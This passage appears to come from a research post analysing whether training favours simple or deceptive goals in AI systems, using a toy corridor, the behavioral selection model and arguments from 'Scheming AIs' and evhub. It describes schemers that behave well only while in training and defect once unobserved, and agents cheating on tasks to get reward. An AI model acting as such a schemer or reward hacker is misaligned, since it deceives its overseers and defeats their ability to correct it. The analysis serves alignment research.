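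The corrected argument assumes that the system behaves well in training whatever the slot contains, which is true only of a system that understands it is in training and schemes. Its defender agrees that this is far beyond the CoinRun agents, and doubts that it is a good way to think about today's leading language models. Another participant points out that placing the coin randomly in a couple of percent of the CoinRun agents' training episodes was enough to fix the problem Langosco and colleagues had found. Countless strange policies would also have fitted those episodes, but the agents learned to go to the coin.

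The argument also gives no reason to expect a simple goal, even though it is based on the simplicity of the whole program. If a simple instruction fills the slot with random bits, the resulting goal is probably complicated, because most long strings have no short description.

The probability that each goal ends up in the slot also depends on how the slot encodes goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate this. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. There is no correct answer until we specify how to draw the chord. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle.

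In the comments, a reader proposes filling the goal slot of an AIXI agent with random bit strings, weighted toward shorter ones, and bets that a particular odd goal would almost never come up. The post's author agrees that some encodings look stranger than others, but suspects that none is privileged. The author points out that, of the possible DNA strings that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, the vast majority might produce animals without legs. Yet real animals that intelligent often have legs, because evolution selected for them. Similarly, what training selects for could matter much more than the number of possible goals or their average length.

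### Testing for a goal slot

Behaviour alone can't show whether a network has a goal slot, because a network with a slot and one without can compute the same function. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer, since researchers had limited ways to interpret networks and no precise general definition of an optimizer. But the definition of a goal slot suggests a test. An experimenter could find a part that seems to hold the goal, overwrite it with a different goal, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and see whether the network pursues the new goal as skilfully as the old one.

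In the corridor, changing the target on the planning agent's map from the coin to cell 3 should make the agent walk to cell 3 from either side. The reflex agent has only a link between the side where it sees the coin and the direction it steps, so no single change like this would work on it. Reversing the link would make it walk away from the coin, but couldn't make it stop in the middle.

An experimenter could still mistake a belief for a goal. If a change makes the agent represent the coin as being on the left when it is on the right, the agent will walk left even though its goal is still the coin. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to check that the agent's predictions about the world hadn't changed, for example by reading the coin's position from another part of the network. The new goal should also be one the network never pursued in training, because a network with separate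 habits for two familiar goals could switch between them without having a planner that works for other goals.

Networks might pass such a test to different degrees. One might accept any location as its target but be unable to represent a goal such as "never enter the same cell twice". Another might have a slot that controls its behaviour in some situations, while habits control it in the rest. If a network passed, researchers could compare how many parameters it takes to write different goals into the slot, which would let them measure the last term of the sum.

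## Meanings of "the simplest goal consistent with training"

The prediction that training produces "the simplest goal consistent with training" would still be too ambiguous to test even if researchers could find a network's goal slot and measure how many parameters each goal takes up. A goal can be consistent with training in at least three ways, and "simplest" has at least six meanings. In the corridor, different combinations of these meanings give different goals, and some give none.

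### Three kinds of consistency

A goal is *reward-consistent* if every policy that is optimal for it gets a perfect score in training. This depends only on the goal and the training environment, so one can check it before training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) uses a similar idea, the *training-compatible goal set*, which is the set of goals consistent with the training rewards. It assumes that the trained agent learns one of these goals, and proves that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

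The definition requires every optimal policy for the goal to have a perfect score. If one were enough, the zero reward would qualify, because "always move right" is one of its many optimal policies, and no goal is simpler than zero. A stricter definition would require the goal to assign the same numbers as the training reward in every training situation. That would exclude R_right multiplied by one half, even though it leads to the same moves as R_right in every environment.

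A goal is *behaviour-consistent* if the agent's planner, given that goal, produces the trained agent's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* uses this idea to consider which of the goals "compatible with the behaviour we see" in training an AI system might have adopted. If an optimal agent has only one way to get a perfect score, as on the corridor's training inputs, the behaviour-consistent goals are exactly the reward-consistent ones. But suppose two routes to a coin are equally short and the agent always takes the southern one. A goal with a tiny bonus for the northern route is then reward-consistent but not behaviour-consistent. If the agent still makes mistakes after training, a reward-consistent goal can explain them only if we assume the planner isn't optimal.

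A goal is *selection-consistent* if an agent that has it behaves in a way that training keeps, even if good behaviour is only a means to the goal. Suppose we add a lamp to the corridor that the agent can see, and the lamp is on during training and off afterwards. The agent wants to enter cell 1 in as many episodes as possible. It knows that if it ever fails to reach the coin in training, training will replace its goal. Ten training episodes remain, with the coin in cell 5, followed by a hundred episodes in which nobody interferes.

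If the agent walks left now, it gets 1 and then loses its goal. If it walks right for ten episodes and then left for a hundred, and each episode counts for 99% as much as the one before, its total is about 57, so it behaves perfectly until the lamp goes out. But if each episode counts for only half as much as the one before, the later visits to cell 1 are worth a total of about 0.002, and the agent walks left at once. Whether the goal is selection-consistent therefore depends on how much the agent values later episodes and on what it believes about training.

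The table compares four goals, assuming an optimal planner and a trained agent that always moves right.

| Goal | Reward-consistent | Behaviour-consistent on all inputs | Selection-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach cell 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Get the coin | Yes | No, because the planner would go left for a coin on the left | Yes |
| Reach cell 1 | No | No | Yes, if the agent is patient and understands training |
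| Zero | No | Only if the planner breaks ties by going right | Only if the planner breaks ties by going right |

### How selection combines with a prior

Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the *behavioral selection model* in December 2025 to predict which motivations AI systems will have. It describes *cognitive patterns*, which are parts of a system's thinking, such as motivations, that influence its actions. A pattern leads to actions, and their consequences, such as a high reward, affect whether training strengthens or weakens the pattern. According to the model, the patterns most likely to influence the system after training are those that cause their own selection through the actions they lead to in training.

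Three kinds of motivation do well by this standard. *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something closely tied to selection, such as reward. *Schemers* seek selection because it will give them power later. *Kludges* are collections of narrower aims that happen to suit the training tasks, such as flattering the user or writing code just to pass the tests.

All three can lead to the same behaviour in training, so selection can't distinguish between them, but according to a later clarification of the model, they can behave very differently afterwards. A system that cheats on its training tasks because it wants reward may look for creative new ways to get reward once it becomes more capable. If its cheating is just part of a kludge, it is less likely to pursue strategies unlike any it used in training.

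Using the model to predict which motivation is most likely also requires a prior, and simplicity is only one factor that could affect it. Another is how much reasoning a motivation requires that doesn't improve the system's score. Unlike a fitness-seeker, a schemer has to work out why good behaviour serves its long-term goal.

A simple formula illustrates how a prior and selection can combine. Let P(m) be the prior probability of a motivation m, and suppose that each round of training multiplies its weight by its fitness w(m). After n rounds its weight is

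P(m) × w(m)ⁿ.

If two motivations are equally fit, training never changes their relative odds. But even a small difference in fitness eventually outweighs the prior. If one motivation starts out 2⁵⁰ times as probable as another but is 1% less fit, the two are equally probable after about 3,450 rounds.

*Scheming AIs* makes a similar point about the number of possible goals. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every honest one, and each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, then reaching an honest goal takes only 100 extra steps, while training a very large model may take more than a million. The numbers are invented, and something in training still has to favour the honest goal, but the example shows that training could reach an honest goal even if scheming goals vastly outnumber honest ones.

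*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training favours reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because training in any environment can improve reasoning about reward, as long as the improvements carry over, while a habit that works in only one environment improves only through training there. In the model, more variety can make up for a low prior probability of reward-seeking. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so multiplying the variety by a roughly fixed factor makes up for each tenfold drop in the prior.

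The simplicity of a motivation can also be misleading. "Get reward" is a short goal, but an agent with this goal still has to learn how to get reward in each task. If that is as hard as learning a kludge of good habits directly, simplicity gives no reason to expect training to produce the short goal.

Gradient descent may also settle on a nearby goal, whether or not it is the simplest. *Scheming AIs* describes an agent that is trained to collect gold coins but has learned to want round gold things in the current episode. This goal is slightly wrong, because some training levels contain round gold objects that aren't coins. Training could correct the concept to "gold coins", or it could remove the time limit and produce a schemer that wants round gold things forever. Carlsmith thinks correcting the concept may be no bigger a change than removing the time limit. Removing the limit might make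 the goal shorter, but gradient descent follows small improvements in reward, and he doubts that partly removing the limit would increase reward.

The clarification of the behavioral selection model adds that the model leaves out reflection, which may be the main cause of AI systems' motivations. A system might reconsider its goals, or pick up new ones from other systems after training, much as culture has shaped human motives. Its later goals could then differ from those that training selected.

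### Six meanings of "simplest"

We still need a way to rank the consistent goals. If any planner is allowed, the simplest goal is the reward function R with the lowest K(R) such that p(R) = π for *some* planner p. This is the zero reward, whatever the agent does.

Another option is to choose the planner and goal with the lowest joint complexity K(p, R) such that p(R) = π. The degenerate pairs are then at or near the minimum. For the policy "always move right", the chosen goal could be zero, "press right" or "avoid pressing right", depending on complexity differences of a few bits that vary between programming languages.

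If we fix a planner p*, the simplest goal could be the R with the lowest K(R) among those for which p*(R) = π, or among those that are reward-consistent. These conditions can give different answers. Suppose that p* is optimal and that we measure a goal's complexity by its number of non-zero rewards across the corridor's twelve input-move pairs. "Reach cell 5" and "get the coin" each have two non-zero rewards. But a single reward, for entering cell 5 when the coin is there, is enough to guarantee a perfect score in training, so it is the simplest reward-consistent goal by this measure. It doesn't determine what the agent will do when the coin is on the left, because every reward is then zero and all eight training-consistent policies are optimal.

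A goal that makes "always move right" the only optimal policy on all six inputs needs at least two non-zero rewards, both for entering cell 5. The simplest such goal is therefore "reach cell 5", although the two rewards can differ in size. We can also measure simplicity by counting the yes-or-no questions needed to state the goal. "Reach cell 5" needs one, about whether the move enters cell 5, while the goal with a single reward needs a second question about the coin. So the simplest reward-consistent goal depends on whether we count rewards or questions.

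The phrase can also mean the goal that an attribution rule assigns to the simplest policy consistent with training. In the corridor, the policy with the smallest decision tree is "always move right". Depending on which of the rules described earlier we use, its goal is "reach the right end" or "press right", or it has no goal. In the ten-by-ten maze, this meaning predicts the wall-follower, while pairing the shortest goal with an optimal planner predicts the shortest path.

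The simplest goal could also be the one that is shortest to specify in the network's own concepts. If W is the network's world model, this is the goal g with the lowest ℓ(g | W), where ℓ counts the extra parameters needed to make the network pursue g. In the corridor, the simplest goal depends on whether the network can more easily point to the coin or to the right-hand end. The reflex agent has no part that points to either, so it has no simplest goal in this sense.

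*Scheming AIs* suggests that things that mattered in training may be easier for a network to point to. To people, "threat" seems a simpler concept than "hydrogen", plausibly because threats mattered more to our ancestors. Carlsmith adds that the same effect would make the goal that developers intended, and reward itself, easier to point to, since both matter a great deal in training. Some writers count wanting reward among the simple goals, but evhub thinks that reward is usually complex to specify in terms of the agent's environment. "The reward" could mean the value of a mathematical function, for example, or the state of particular transistors.

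Finally, we could choose the goal whose networks fill the most parameter space. Let A be a rule that assigns a goal to each setting θ of the weights. The goal's share is

V(g) = ∫ 1[A(θ) = g] P_par(θ) dθ, taken over the weights that pass training.

If A depends only on the policy, V(g) is g's share of the induced prior, restricted to policies that pass training. With the decision-tree probabilities, the largest share in the corridor is 8/13, which belongs to whatever goal we attribute to "always move right". If A uses the network's internals, the network must contain a separable goal for A to identify.

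The goal with the largest share of parameter space does not necessarily require the fewest parameters. Suppose one goal requires 20 weights to lie in particular quarters of their ranges and another requires 21, but the network could implement the first goal in only one place and the second in any of 40. The extra weight divides the second goal's share by four and the choice of places multiplies it by 40, so the second goal fills about ten times as much space as the first.

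Defining the simplest goal by its share of parameter space also risks circularity. *Scheming AIs* uses the term "trivial simplicity" for calling a hypothesis simple just because it is probable. If a thousand people in a town are equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", and one could call it simpler for that reason alone. Occam's razor makes a substantive claim because it uses a measure of simplicity separate from probability. If "simplest" only means "fills the most parameter space", then the claim that random networks tend to have the simplest goal is true by definition.

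| Meaning of "simplest goal" | Answer in the corridor | What it presupposes | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest, with any planner | Zero | Nothing about how the agent plans | Empty: the answer is the same for every agent |
| Part of the shortest planner-goal pair | Zero, "press right" or "avoid pressing right" | A programming language | Nearly tied |
| Shortest, with an optimal planner | "Reach cell 5", or "enter cell 5 when the coin is there" | A planner and a measure of a goal's length | May leave the behaviour outside training undetermined |
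| Goal of the simplest policy | "Reach the right end", "press right" or none | A measure of a policy's complexity and an attribution rule | Undefined until we choose a rule |
| Shortest in the network's own concepts | The coin or the right end, whichever is easier to point to | A goal slot | Undefined for the reflex agent |
| Fills the most parameter space | Whatever goal "always move right" has, if we use decision trees as a stand-in | A distribution over weights, and either an attribution rule or a separable goal | Not a measure of length |

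### Which meanings the evidence supports

The experiments with random networks measured how much parameter space each *function* fills, so they are evidence about which policies are likely. They bear on the goal of the simplest policy, and on the parameter-space meaning if the attribution rule A looks only at the policy. In both cases, we still need A to get from a policy to a goal. The experiments also show only a tendency. Networks with a strong bias spread their prior about evenly over levels of complexity, so we shouldn't assume that training finds the simplest policy that passes.

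The experiments only indirectly support the meaning that takes the shortest goal under an optimal planner. If an optimal agent's policy is simple, at least one goal that explains it is about as simple, but the agent may have a different goal. The experiments don't support the two meanings that don't specify the planner, because the zero reward and the degenerate pairs fit complex policies as well as simple ones.

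For goals expressed in a network's own concepts, we would need to know that the network has a separable goal and that training favours short mechanisms as well as simple functions. The experiments measured neither. The same is true of parameter space when rule A depends on the network's internals.

### A claim that changes its meaning

In the talk that adds up the lengths of the world model, planner and goal, evhub claims that deceptive networks are the simplest, at least when the training objective is fairly complex. He compares three kinds of network, nicknamed after Jesus Christ, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal. The "Christs" have the developers' objective built in, the "Luthers" have a pointer to a description of it, as Luther looked to the Bible, and the "Pascals" are deceptive. All three understand what the developers want and behave perfectly in training. A Pascal can have almost any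 long-term goal, so "consistent" means selection-consistent throughout the argument.

But "simplest" changes its meaning twice. At first, evhub defines simplicity as the length of the code for the algorithm that the weights implement, which concerns the whole network. He then describes it as the number of bits needed to find something in the space of all models, and estimates this by counting the models of each kind. That is closer to a claim about parameter space. Next he assumes that all the networks have the same world model and planner, and compares the shortest goal that each kind can have, expressed in the network's own concepts.

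Anyone who accepts what Carlsmith calls "simplicity realism", the view that different measures all track one objective kind of simplicity, can easily miss these changes, but the measures can disagree. Suppose there is one honest goal of 50 bits and 1,024 deceptive goals of 40 bits each, and that each extra bit halves a goal's probability. Deception is ahead by 10 bits if we compare only the shortest goal of each kind, and by 20 if we add up the probabilities of all the goals of each kind. If the honest goal took 38 bits instead, it would be the shortest goal, but a deceptive goal would still be 256 times as likely overall as the honest one.

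The size of the gap matters to evhub's conclusion. He thinks developers may be "some number of bits underwater", meaning that training favours deception by that many bits. He says 10 bits might be fairly easy to overcome, while 10,000 might require fundamentally changing how training works.

He justifies using the shortest goal by saying that, under a simplicity prior, the simplest member of a class usually approximates the whole class well. A theorem supports this for programs that all print the same output, since the shortest one has at least a fixed fraction of their total probability. But deceptive networks with different goals do different things after training, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. In the corridor, the approximation fails for the six odd policies, which together are more probable than the simpler "move towards the coin".

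Counting networks is also harder than counting goals. According to evhub, there is essentially only one Christ, because there is only one way to have exactly the right objective. But reordering a hidden layer of 40 different units gives about 8 × 10⁴⁷ networks that all compute the same thing. Deceptive networks have such copies too, so the ratio between the kinds may be unaffected, but finding it requires measuring parameter space rather than counting goals.

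The comparison of goals also depends on what the weights store. A commenter who discussed the argument with evhub says it assumes a very simple world model, perhaps little more than the laws of physics, and a network that works out everything else while running. The weights of such a network might contain no concept of honesty, so an honest goal would have to spell the concept out. Carlsmith also estimates a goal's length given a world model, but his estimate that a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters assumes that the network already stores the concept and only needs to point to it.

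The claim means something different if we apply simplicity to policies, which most of the evidence is about. In the corridor with the lamp, the patient agent that wants cell 1 moves right while the lamp is on and left when it is off. As a decision tree, this policy has three nodes, while "always move right" has one. The schemer's policy is more complex, although its goal, "reach cell 1", is as short as "reach cell 5".

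The following argument, which is original, extends this to other schemers. Take any program for a policy that behaves well when the lamp is on and badly when it is off. Add a line that tells the program that the lamp is always on. The result is a program for a policy that always behaves well, and it is only c bits longer, where c is the length of the added line. If π_S is the schemer's policy and π_H is the well-behaved one, then

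K(π_H) ≤ K(π_S) + c.

This conclusion changes little even if there are many schemers. Suppose a policy's probability is the sum of 2^(−length) over all the programs that compute it. Adding the line turns each program for any of these schemers into a different program for a well-behaved policy, so all the schemers together can be at most 2^c times as probable as the well-behaved policies. c doesn't depend on how complicated the developers' objective is, because a schemer's policy already contains all the good behaviour that training demands. evhub argues that deceptive networks should eventually be favoured as the objective gets more complex, because only the other kinds of network have to specify it. That may be true of goals in a slot, but it is false of policies under this prior.

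The argument has limits. Real systems have no lamp, and if a schemer recognises training by many subtle signs, making every input look like training may take a long program. Networks follow this kind of prior only roughly, and the prior ignores computing time. One of the programs for the well-behaved policy is a schemer that wrongly believes its training never ends. It would behave harmlessly as long as it believed this, but its goal would still be to reach cell 1.
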